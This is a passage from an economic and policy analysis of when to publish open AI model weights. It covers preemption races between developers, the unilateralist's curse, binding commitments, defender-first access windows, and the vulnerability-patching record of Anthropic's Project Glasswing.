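Estimates of a release's marginal risk can easily leave out the help it gives to the next developer. Habibi found that research activity among people working on language models increased significantly after Meta released LLaMA, an early open-weight model. A release can therefore bring forward later ones, whose developers will count it as part of their baseline. The earlier release's full marginal risk includes the harm from any releases it makes possible or speeds up, though this is much harder to estimate than the direct harm.

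The risks may also not simply add up, because defences can improve between releases. If each release adds one percentage point of risk but defenders remove half of the accumulated risk before the next one, the accumulated risk never exceeds two points. Kapoor and colleagues expect marginal risk to change as models and society's defences develop. This is less reassuring when releases come closer together, because defenders have less time to catch up.

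A limit on total risk would address the problem more directly. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) weigh openness against marginal risk, but they also keep "red lines", which are outcomes unacceptable in themselves, and "yellow lines", which give early warning of those outcomes. They recommend setting the warning levels lower for open models because a developer can do little after release. Z.ai helped write the framework, which came out about two months after the Anthropic researchers criticised the safeguards on GLM-5.3.

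Such a limit works only if developers stop before reaching it. Once published models have taken the risk past the limit, withholding another model will not lower the risk, because nobody can recall the models already published. The marginal comparison is then the right one again for the next decision, even if earlier decisions were mistakes.

Including rivals' expected releases in the baseline can also mislead developers. Suppose three developers have equal models and each expects the other two to publish. Each can honestly estimate that its own release would add almost no risk, so all three publish a model that none would have released alone. To avoid this, a developer should include a rival's future release in the baseline only to the extent that the rival would publish regardless of what the developer does.

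## Why competing developers release too early

The probability of a rival's release, which we have treated as fixed so far, also depends on what the rival expects other developers to do. If a developer expects a competitor to publish its weights in June, it may publish its own in May, and a competitor that expects this may aim for April. This behavior, which economists call preemption, can make two developers skip a stage that both would rather run.

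### How a race uses up the gain from waiting

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) created the standard model of preemption. Two firms each choose when to adopt a new technology, and neither can undo its choice. Waiting makes adoption cheaper, but the first firm to adopt earns extra profit until the second one does.

Suppose that a firm would adopt in December if it didn't have to worry about its rival. The rival would then do better by adopting in late November, so the first firm should move to mid-November, and so on. The firms stop moving earlier once going first and going second are equally profitable, say in March. Before March, adoption is so expensive that each firm would rather let the other go first. One firm therefore adopts in March, and the other adopts much later, at the date most profitable for it. Both earn the same,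 because the added expense of adopting early cancels out the leader's gain from going first.

*On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) confirms that this result does not depend on firms being able to act at any instant. If firms can act only on set dates, the symmetric outcome approaches the same result as the dates get closer together.

However, if a firm gains little by going first, both firms can wait and adopt together at a late date. This works when waiting is worth at least as much to each firm as the best it could do by leading earlier.

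### Two developers with equal models

Suppose developers A and B each have the model from the running example. The two models are equally dangerous, and once one is public, releasing the other adds nothing. If both developers wait six months and share the results of one stage, the outcome is worth 61.4. If either releases now, the outcome is worth 50. To isolate the effect of the race, suppose the developers count all of society's gains and harms, and divide the total between them according to who releases first.

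| A's choice | B's choice | Values to A and B if the first mover gets 70% | Values to A and B if the first mover gets 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | Release now | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 |
| Release now | Run the stage | 35 and 15 | 27.5 and 22.5 |
| Run the stage | Release now | 15 and 35 | 22.5 and 27.5 |
| Run the stage | Run the stage | 30.7 and 30.7 | 30.7 and 30.7 |

If the first mover gets 70%, A should release now whatever B does. Releasing gives A 35 instead of 30.7 if B waits, and 25 instead of 15 if B releases. B is in the same position, so both release now and get 25, although each would have got 30.7 if both had waited.

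With a first-mover share of only 55%, A should wait if it expects B to wait and release if it expects B to release, so the developers may both wait or both rush. Waiting together is possible only if the first mover's share is at most 61.4%.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) shows that competition can even lengthen a delay. Two firms can each pay to start research on the same invention, and only the first to succeed gets the patent. The patent's value fluctuates, so both firms have a reason to wait before starting. Once one firm starts, the other risks losing the patent while it waits, so it starts sooner than it otherwise would. This shortens the leader's head start, and a firm that foresees this may not start at all.

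In Weeds's model, firms competing for a patent either start research one after the other, waiting less than they would if they cooperated, or hold back and start together, later than a firm without a rival would. Weeds compares the second case to a long-distance race in which the runners stay in a pack until one breaks away. Joint delay is more likely when the patent's value is volatile and research succeeds slowly.

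Publishing weights first may also give a developer only a short lead, because competitors can study the model and build on it. Developers would then have less reason to race to publish weights than to race to launch a hosted service.

### A model of AI release dates

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies preemption to two AI firms. The quality of each firm's model rises with development time, at a diminishing rate, and the harm from releasing it falls as quality rises. The first firm to release gets a share α of the market, which is more than half. A firm that releases at time t earns:

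e^(−rt) × value of a model of that quality × market share

In Qi's main example, the discount rate r is 10%, α is 70%, quality is 1 − e^(−t), and harm is the square of the missing quality. Time is in arbitrary units. The qualities in the table follow from the formula.

| Who chooses the date | Release date | Quality | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing firms | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.587 |
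| Two competing firms that pay a tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.109 |
| One firm without a rival | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.702 |
| Society | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.705 |

Releasing first at 0.38 is worth 0.21 to a firm, the same as releasing second at 2.40. The firms release earlier than is best for society because they ignore the harm and because each is afraid of being second. In this example, the fear of being second accounts for nearly all of the earliness, since a single firm that ignores the harm releases only slightly too early.

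That result depends on the assumption that better models are safer. Under that assumption, a firm that takes the time to make a good product also makes a safe one. With open weights, a more capable model may be more dangerous, and further development would not necessarily make its release safer.

Qi probably also overstates the loss from racing. The welfare figure assumes that both firms release at 0.38. But they would then split the market and get only 0.15 each, less than the 0.21 a firm would get by following later. In Fudenberg and Tirole's solution, one firm would release at 0.38 and the other at 2.40. Welfare would then be about 0.06, and the loss from racing would be about half as large.

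In an extension of the model, a firm can release in stages, starting with a narrow release to learn about the risks, but it then captures only part of the market. Firms use fewer and shorter stages when the first-mover advantage is larger. Competition therefore discourages staged release even when firms know that the stages would teach them about the risks.

### Would a mandatory delay make models worse?

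Qi claims that a mandatory waiting period lowers the quality of released models. If firms had to announce that a model was finished, freeze it and wait for a regulator to review it, Qi argues, they would race to announce first. They would still release at time 0.38, so they would have to freeze their models earlier. A waiting period of 0.19 would cut quality from 0.32 to 0.17 and welfare from −0.587 to −1.144.

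The paper's own equations do not support this. The waiting period postpones the leader's and the follower's profits by the same amount, so they are still equal when a firm announces at 0.38. Firms would freeze their models on the same date as before and release them later with the same quality.

The argument holds if something else fixes the release date, such as a promised launch, because time spent on review then reduces the time left for development. Qi acknowledges that it fails if developers can keep improving the model while they wait. A regulator should therefore let a developer fix problems during a stage, and retest the model afterwards.

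### When a catastrophe would hit everyone

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that developers would not slow down even if a mistake could be catastrophic for them too. Tan models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks, and does not cover the publication of weights.

Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the loss to each side in a catastrophe, I the cost of deploying and S the share of V that goes to the side that comes second. The two sides' expected values are:

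Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same for leading and following, so it doesn't affect which is better. Leading is better once V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π].

For example, let π be 90%, I be 10, D be 900 and S be zero. Each side will try to deploy first once V exceeds about 11, but deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if V exceeds 111, and for the two sides together only if V exceeds 211. Tan calls the range from 11 to 111 the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper end of this region to 211 but leaves the lower end at 11, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring either side from trying to deploy first.

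This result requires each side to be certain that the other will deploy anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. If there is instead a 50% chance that when one side holds back, the other will too, and nothing happens, the first threshold rises from 11 to 61 and depends on D again. Tan assumes the race is already under way, and contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose beforehand whether to cooperate. In that model, cooperation is stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

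Tan's model is of little use for deciding when to publish weights, because a developer that publishes them shares the prize with its rivals. Tan's "saviour premium" is more relevant. It is the additional reason to go first that a side has when it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of safety at 90% and the rival's at 80%, the premium is 0.1 × 900 = 90. A developer might similarly hurry to publish weights with good safeguards before a careless rival publishes its own. But this prevents harm only if the rival then does not publish or people who would have misused the rival's model cannot do so, and publishing first does not guarantee either.

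### The most optimistic developer decides

Developers can also release too early when nobody wants to be first. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some action alone, and each estimates its value with an independent error. If the action is harmful and each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is:

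1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose releasing a model has a true value of −1, and each developer releases it if their own estimate of that value is positive. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single developer would release the model by mistake 16% of the time, but at least one of four would do so about half the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who introduced rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced them, so the rabbits would arrive if just one of those people thought it harmless.

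In the running example, a stage misses 40% of dangerous models. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models and run independent stages. If each acts on its own result, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

Competing developers would do much better by pooling their results. If the prior probability of danger is 5%, one alarm in five stages leaves that probability at about 2%, so they should all release. Two alarms raise it to about 36%, so they should all withhold. Under this rule, they would release a dangerous model 9% of the time and a safe one 98% of the time. If they all used the same tests, their mistakes would tend to coincide, and both the curse and the benefit of pooling would be smaller.

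Developers that cannot share results can require stronger evidence before acting. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the true values of possible actions vary around zero as widely as the errors in agents' estimates of them. A lone agent should act on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

Requiring every developer to agree to a release would overcorrect, because the most pessimistic developer would decide for all of them and they would release too few safe models.

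*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their rule against acting alone. This is a fair reason not to condemn unilateral action in general, but it is a weaker defence of publishing weights, because nobody can reverse the publication and that makes the curse more damaging.

### What developers count and what society counts

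As shown earlier, a developer that counts only a tenth of the harm would release its model even after an alarm. If A and B both counted only a tenth, waiting together would be worth 39.6 to each, and releasing together now would be worth 45.3. Both would choose to release now, so an agreement that served only their own interests would not delay either release.

Profits can instead push a developer to withhold the weights. Suppose it would earn 20 by selling hosted access, but publishing the weights would end those sales and bring it only 5 in reputation and outside improvements. It would withhold the weights even if it were certain that the model was safe and that release was worth 100 to society.

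Habibi finds evidence of this motive. For-profit organisations were 14% to 18% less likely than others to open a language model, and developers were less likely to open models that were far ahead of existing open ones. Large technology companies were about 20% more likely to open a model than other for-profit organisations, which Habibi explains by saying they can use outside improvements in many of their own products. A company that dominated those uses would gain less from outside help, so the theory predicts that medium-sized owners are the most open.

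A firm that is behind may also publish its weights to reduce the leader's advantage. Qi interprets Meta's release of Llama this way and argues that the threat of an open rival makes the leader hurry. Developers with little to sell are therefore the most likely to publish too early. Those with a large lead are the most likely to withhold for too long, so a claim that a model is too dangerous to publish needs as much checking as a claim that it is safe.

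### Commitments and shared prizes

In the table where the first mover gets 70%, a developer that releases early while the other waits gains 4.3. If the penalty for releasing early is larger than this, each developer does better to wait as long as the other does, so both may wait. Waiting is better whatever the other does once the penalty is above 10. The penalty could be a fine, a lost contract or damage to the developer's reputation.

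Qi finds that binding commitments could move both releases from 0.38 to 2.40, which is nearly as good as the social optimum, but that unenforceable promises change nothing. Commey assumes that a laboratory can commit to the release date it announces, but competition makes this difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development or delay deployment when its safety measures lagged behind. Qi quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. This is evidence that one-sided pledges are fragile, but weaker evidence that mutual ones are, because a mutual pledge would remove the reason Kaplan gave.

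Checking on rivals' progress doesn't always prevent an early release. Tan argues that a leader can slow down if it knows its rival is far behind, but a developer that learns its rival has almost finished may rush to deploy first.

Another remedy is to reduce the advantage of being first. In Tan's example above, the second side would need to get about 47% of the prize for competition to stop causing deployment too early for society. The two weight developers need a smaller change. Joint waiting becomes possible for them if the first mover's share falls from 70% to 61.4% or less. Common file formats and tools that work with any model would probably help, because users could switch more easily when a second model came out. Liability would also help by making developers count more of the harm.

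### Standards, windows and borders

A minimum standard forbids release until a model passes a test. In Qi's model, the right standard produces the best outcome because a firm gains nothing by rushing. A standard that is too strict delays useful models needlessly. The regulator must also be able to measure safety, which for weights means testing versions that people have modified. Qi notes that Europe's standards bodies have repeatedly missed deadlines for the technical standards behind the EU's AI Act. If nobody can define a standard precisely, it may only delay release for an uncertain length of time.

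A mandated window is easier to enforce because enforcement only requires checking the release date. If it binds both developers in the table, and they run the tests and withhold their models after an alarm, each gets 30.7 instead of 25. If they wait six months and release anyway, their total is 38.6, less than the 50 from releasing immediately. A window meant for learning should therefore come with a duty to test and a rule about which findings stop the release.

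Neither remedy works well if it applies in only one country. Suppose only A faces a penalty of more than 10 for releasing early. A will wait, but B will release now and get 35. The early release still happens, and the only change is that A loses ground to B. Qi warns that developers may release earlier in countries without a standard. This is a bigger problem for weights than for hosted models. A government can order a company to block a hosted service in its territory, but it is much harder to stop people from downloading weights published abroad.

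Competition can also undermine release stages that give defenders early access to a model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models releases from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview and finds that welfare depends on the gap between the defenders' model and the attackers', not on how capable the models are. Giving defenders a new model first leaves attackers one generation behind. That gap closes if a foreign developer publishes equally capable weights, regardless of domestic law.

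A national window can still be useful if it ends before foreign developers catch up. Open models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months, according to the estimates in the previous section, so a six-month window might not end in time. A country that wants longer windows needs agreements with the other countries whose developers could publish an equivalent model.

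## Delay as time to prepare instead of time to learn

A developer that expects to learn nothing from a delay may still have reason to wait, because others can use the time to make a dangerous release less harmful. For example, software companies can fix flaws that the model would help attackers find, and banks can tighten their fraud checks.

### What preparation is worth

Suppose the developer in the running example runs no test and releases its model after six months. Each month of preparation removes 5% of the original harm, or 45 of the 900. After six months, a dangerous release would cause 630 in harm and a safe one would be worth 88. The expected value is 0.95 × 88 − 0.05 × 630 = 52.1, compared with 50 for releasing now. Without preparation, the same delay would have reduced the expected value to 38.6, so preparation adds 13.5.

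Let p be the probability of danger, H the harm, c the monthly loss from delaying a safe release and r the share of the original harm that a month of preparation removes. Another month is worthwhile if:

p × r × H > (1 − p) × c

With the example's numbers, r must be above 1.9 / 45, or about 4.2% a month. The required rate is 22% a month for a developer with a 1% prior and 2% a month for one with a 10% prior.

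Preparation can also make release acceptable to a developer that would otherwise withhold the weights. With an 11% prior, the expected value is −10 for releasing now and 9 for releasing after six months of preparation. Preparation raises the decision threshold from 10% to 12.3% (88 / 718), whereas a delay without preparation lowers it to 8.9%.

If each month of delay removed 5% of the original harm, the developer should wait 20 months, until no harm was left. But defenders would probably deal with the easiest problems first, so each month would remove less harm than the last. If each month removes about 5% of the remaining harm, the best delay is about 3.4 months, and it gains only 0.6.

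Preparation adds less value when the developer also runs a test. If the developer runs the original six-month test while others prepare, the expected value is 0.9025 × 88 − 0.02 × 630 = 66.8. That is 5.4 more than with the test alone, whereas preparation without a test is worth 13.5. The test stops 60% of dangerous releases, so preparation can reduce the harm only from the other 40%.

Preparation keeps more of its value than testing when a rival may release first, because fixed flaws stay fixed after the rival's release, while an unfinished test becomes useless. In this example, a rival's release ends the loss from waiting and the gain from preparing at the same time, so the break-even rate stays at 4.2%. With a 10% monthly hazard of a rival release, the six-month delay gains 1.6 instead of 2.1. The gain is smaller if defenders need the first few months to set up, because a rival may release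 before they have fixed anything.

### From disclosure deadlines to adaptation buffers

Security researchers use delay in this way when they keep a newly found flaw quiet until the software's vendor can fix it. Commey compares early access for defenders to a 2008 model by Arora, Telang and Xu of how long that wait should be. In their model, a coordinator sets the deadline and the vendor decides when to ship a patch. If the coordinator publishes immediately, attackers learn of the flaw before users can protect themselves, but if it never publishes, the vendor can put off the work. The best deadline gives the vendor time to write a patch while still pushing it to start.

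The usual disclosure deadline today is 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if the vendor finishes early. *The Oracle's Gambit* says such a deadline protects users under three conditions. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the vendor must be able to patch it before they find it, and users must have time to install the patch before attackers can use it to work out the flaw. AI makes all three less likely to hold. Attackers can use AI agents to find the same flaw cheaply, and they now need hours rather than days or weeks to turn a patch into a working attack.

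Even before these changes, the benefits of disclosure were in doubt. *The Oracle's Gambit* cites a 2005 article by Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software much better.

Later work applied the idea to AI in general. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. Society can do this by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying their effects. In 2025 Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its spread to nearly everyone. She argued for using that time to build defences instead of trying to prevent the spread.

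A developer that delays releasing its weights may lengthen this buffer, but it has a harder problem than someone reporting a single flaw. The reporter knows which vendor has to act and can put pressure on it. A capable model threatens every system whose flaws it can find, and most owners of those systems don't know what they need to fix.

### Whether defenders finish before attackers

A defender-first window tries to solve this problem by giving selected defenders the model before the public gets it. Commey's Proposition 5 calculates the chance that they deploy their protection in time, meaning before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ a year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ a year, and the window lasts τ years, then:

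Chance of success = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

In one of Commey's cases, μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, so defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A one-year window then succeeds with probability 0.111 × 0.989, or 11%. The next table compares this case with Commey's baseline and with a case in which defenders are twice as fast.

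| Average time defenders need | Average time adversaries need | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | Unlimited window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3 months | 7.5% | 9.9% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| 12 months | 3 months | 14.3% | 18.4% | 19.9% | 20.0% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 41.9% | 59.6% | 70.2% | 72.5% |

In the first row, extending the window beyond a year adds almost nothing, while doubling the defenders' speed nearly doubles the chance of success.

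Suppose in the running example, successful deployment would halve the harm and anything less would leave it unchanged. A six-month window would then need about a 51% chance of success to make up for the delay. With Commey's baseline rates, the window would gain 2.0, but with the rates in the first row, it would lose 9.2.

The formula is too strict in treating late deployment as worthless. A patch that arrives after a spy agency has found a substitute can still stop criminals who were waiting for the public release. The formula is too generous in other ways, because it describes one typical deployment and leaves out patches that don't work, uneven installation and leaks from the selected defenders.

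Commey's full model, which also counts other benefits and harms, gives a best window of 1.72 years in the baseline. Commey warns against treating this length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed and only slightly better than releasing the weights immediately with safeguards. Commey instead recommends tying the end of a window to milestones such as tested patches and coverage of important open-source software.

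### A 24-week window for Claude Mythos Preview

*The Oracle's Gambit* also calculates a best window, using a game in which a developer gives a defender its new model and chooses how many weeks later an attacker gets it. Until then the attacker has the previous model. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to attack). Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also work backwards from it to find the flaw. Each side attempts one step a week.

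By the paper's figures, an attacker with Claude Mythos Preview would take about 7 weeks on average to find and exploit a single flaw. A defender with the same model would take about 10 weeks to ship a patch, and users would take another 9 to install it everywhere. An attacker with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, would need nearly 12 weeks, so a defender with early access to the new model could ship the patch first. Withholding the new model from both sides would not create this advantage.

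The best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weekly rounds (168 days) when the defender has two flaws to fix at once, and 12 rounds when there is only one. Compared with immediate public release, the 24-week window lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. It also prevents about as much damage to the defender as three and a half weeks of attacks on a fully exposed flaw would cause.

Language models supplied many of the inputs:

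| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly chance of finding a flaw | 22% with Opus 4.6, 31% with Mythos Preview | Language-model panel |
| Weekly chance of writing an exploit | 14%, 26% | Language-model panel |
| Weekly chance of deriving an exploit from a patch | 17%, 29% | Language-model panel |
| Weekly chance of writing a patch | 24%, 31% | Language-model panel |
| Weekly chance of testing a patch successfully | 29%, 37% | Language-model panel |
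| Share of users who install a shipped patch each week | 11% | Industry data on repair times |
| Loss from each week of withholding | 0.05 | Chosen after trying a range |
| Damage from a week of attacks on a fully exposed flaw | 1 | Unit of measurement |
| Length of the game and number of flaws | 48 weeks, 1 to 3 flaws | Assumptions |

The panel had five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by GPT-5.1. Each estimated the success rates from published benchmark results and developers' reports on their own models. When the researchers varied the rates according to how much the five disagreed, some window was still best in 95% of the trials for Mythos Preview. But five copies of one model reading the same evidence probably make the same mistakes, so their disagreement likely understates the uncertainty. Every trial also assumed that attackers stay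 one generation behind until the window closes, so none tested what happens if attackers find a substitute early.

The 24-week length is less reliable than the conclusion that some window helps. Going from one flaw to two doubles the length, and real defenders may face thousands. The length also depends on how much is lost each week the weights are withheld, and no public data exist on that loss. The researchers set it at 0.05, chosen from the range of values that produce a window of intermediate length. A higher value would shorten the window.

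### Why liability matters

Defenders may not work as fast as these models assume, especially if others would suffer most of the harm from an attack. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, considers a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs every flaw it finds, while the attacker needs only one. A window gives the bank time for repairs before an attack can begin, and the bank's liability for harm determines how hard it tries.

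Making the bank liable for all of the harm is not always best. An attacker who expects repairs will hurry to find a flaw first, so the bank's extra spending on defence may exceed the harm it prevents. A longer window reduces this problem because the bank can do more of the work while the attacker has no access, and if the window is long enough, full liability is best. But if the public would benefit greatly from the model, a shorter window with partial liability may be better.

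Gans also finds that when AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access becomes worthwhile in more cases but the best window does not necessarily get longer. These results apply when the bank's initial exposure to attack is small.

A developer choosing the length of a window should therefore consider what the recipients would lose in an attack. Banks and software companies can respond to liability by hiring more people. Volunteers who maintain free software might respond by quitting, so paying them is probably a better way to speed up their repairs.

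### What happened in Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has put a defender-first window into practice by giving partners access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. It began on 7 April 2026, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. The project had about 50 partners by late May, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that it later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

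The period of exclusive access was short. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* dates the public version, Fable 5, to 9 June, nine weeks after the launch. But the partners kept some of their advantage, because Fable 5 has safeguards that restrict its use for hacking. Anthropic has not published the weights of either model, so Glasswing can show how defenders use early access but not what happens after a weight release.

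Finding flaws proved easy. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report by Anthropic, says that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

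Outsiders cannot see most of the repairs that the partners make to their own products, but Anthropic publishes figures for the open-source software it scans itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the numbers of reports and patches for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
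|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these 23 weeks, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and released about 23 fixes a week. The share of reported flaws they had patched doubled, but the backlog tripled.

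Not everything in the backlog is a dangerous vulnerability. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but 3,225 reports went to maintainers without this check. Some of the confirmed flaws were duplicates or bugs that the maintainers did not intend to fix. Anthropic may also have missed unannounced patches.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gave a lower count of 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault (2026) reported that figure in the trade press in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. KIberblick explains that 217 counts the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. The higher figure measures preparation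 better, because a fix protects users whether or not the maintainers replied.

### Why repairs fell behind

Checking and fixing flaws still takes a lot of human work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) states that people could review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

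Poor reports add to maintainers' work. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner because the bugs were not vulnerabilities. They rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. Since 26 October, according to KIberblick, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made in public because it receives so many. Attackers can therefore read about these flaws as soon as the maintainers can.

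Companies fixing their own code moved faster than volunteer projects. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This fits Gans's argument that defenders do more when they bear the harm, but companies also have more staff, and the figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

Carefully checking flaws before reporting them may also help. KIberblick does this in its own small search for flaws. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick has an interest in promoting this service, and its method may be too slow for thousands of flaws.

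Maintainers released 532 fixes in 164 days from an average backlog of roughly 3,000. In Commey's formula, that is a rate of about 0.4 a year, close to the 0.5 in the case where a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time. Even against the slower adversaries in Commey's baseline, a six-month window would have about a 15% chance of success. The true rate is probably higher, because many of the reports arrived late in the period and some will never need a fix. But a fix does not protect anyone until they install it.

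The panel's estimates in *The Oracle's Gambit* imply that a defender ships a patch about seven weeks after finding a flaw. That is plausible for a single flaw that gets someone's full attention, but it looks too optimistic for one that has to wait behind thousands of others.

By late September, about 24 weeks after Glasswing began, attackers did not have to wait for Anthropic because they could use GLM-5.3, a public open-weight model that is also strong at building complete attacks. More than a month later, maintainers had patched only an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported.

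VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with discovering and found that attackers had exploited only two, which it takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws in time, so it doesn't show whether the window was unnecessary or successful.

### Limits of preparation

Defenders may neglect important work that has nothing to do with the new model, and a commentary in CyberScoop argues that many of the most urgent fixes in US cyber defence are of this kind. Anthropic's advice includes requiring a second form of identification at login and keeping detailed records of network activity. Organisations can do both without early access, so a public warning and a release date may be enough to get them started.

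Some repairs also fail. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious, complex flaws. Both models rarely fixed a flaw completely. Their patches often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or passed the tests without removing its cause. The researchers work for 1Password, a security company, and six difficult flaws are not a representative sample. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on AI patches to clear the backlog unless skilled engineers check them.

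Later changes can undo a successful repair. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove that repeated testing eventually protects an AI system against every attack in a fixed, finite set if testers always have a real chance of finding each remaining attack, every repair works, and later updates preserve earlier protection. If new kinds of attack keep becoming possible, defenders may eventually stop each one but still have some gap open at every moment.

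Selected recipients do not cover every system at risk. City AM's *Why Mythos could destroy Britain’s banking industry* points out that JPMorganChase got access to Mythos as a launch partner while other banks had to wait. In the running example, if recipients who could remove 5% of the harm a month covered only half of the systems at risk, the overall rate would be 2.5%, and the six-month delay would lose 4.7. The delay breaks even only if they cover about 84% of the systems.

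The number of recipients is a poor guide to how many people are protected, because one company's fix can protect millions. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits. A developer with a limited number of places should therefore favour organisations whose software many others depend on.

Adding recipients also makes it more likely that someone will misuse their access or lose control of it. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of doing so each month, the chance of at least one failure in six months is 26% with 50 recipients and 70% with 200. These failures do less damage if recipients have only hosted access.

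People can do little to prepare for some harms. A browser company can release a patch in days, but a hospital may have to replace an old scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates the software. Convincing propaganda has no equivalent of a patch. If half of the harm in the running example had no defence, preparation would have to remove 8.4% of the other half each month to justify the delay.

### How to tell whether a window is working

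The number of flaws found is weak evidence of whether a window is reducing harm. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier responded to the May figures by complaining that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic's ledger partly answers the second complaint because it contains a digital fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can compare with the details when Anthropic publishes them. But the ledger doesn't cover the partners' own repairs, and a count of patches doesn't show whether anyone has installed them.

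Commey recommends recording how long defenders take to get from access to a tested patch, which maintainers the programme covers and how quickly users install the updates. A developer could also measure the remaining danger more directly by using the full model to attack copies of a representative set of systems at the start of the window, then repeating the attempt each month with both old and new attacks. If the developer can break into 100 systems at first and 70 after six months, preparation is removing about 5% of the original vulnerability a month. The sample should include organisations without early access, or it will show only the progress of the best-prepared defenders.

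Some of the improvement might have happened without the window. To estimate how much, the developer could admit similar organisations in random order and compare those that have access with those still waiting. Attacks after the public release would also be evidence, but they would come too late to change the length of the window.

The developer in the running example needs preparation to remove at least 8.4% of the harm in the first two months. If it removes only 2% and nobody expects the pace to improve, each further month will lose about 1.5. The developer should then end the window, even if much work remains, unless someone can speed up the work. For the same reason, Commey's milestones need a final date. Without one, defenders could keep the model to themselves by never finishing, much as a software vendor with no deadline can put off a patch. Glasswing was short of people to check reports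 and write fixes, so paying for more people would probably have achieved more than a longer window.

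## The calculation applied to recent weight releases

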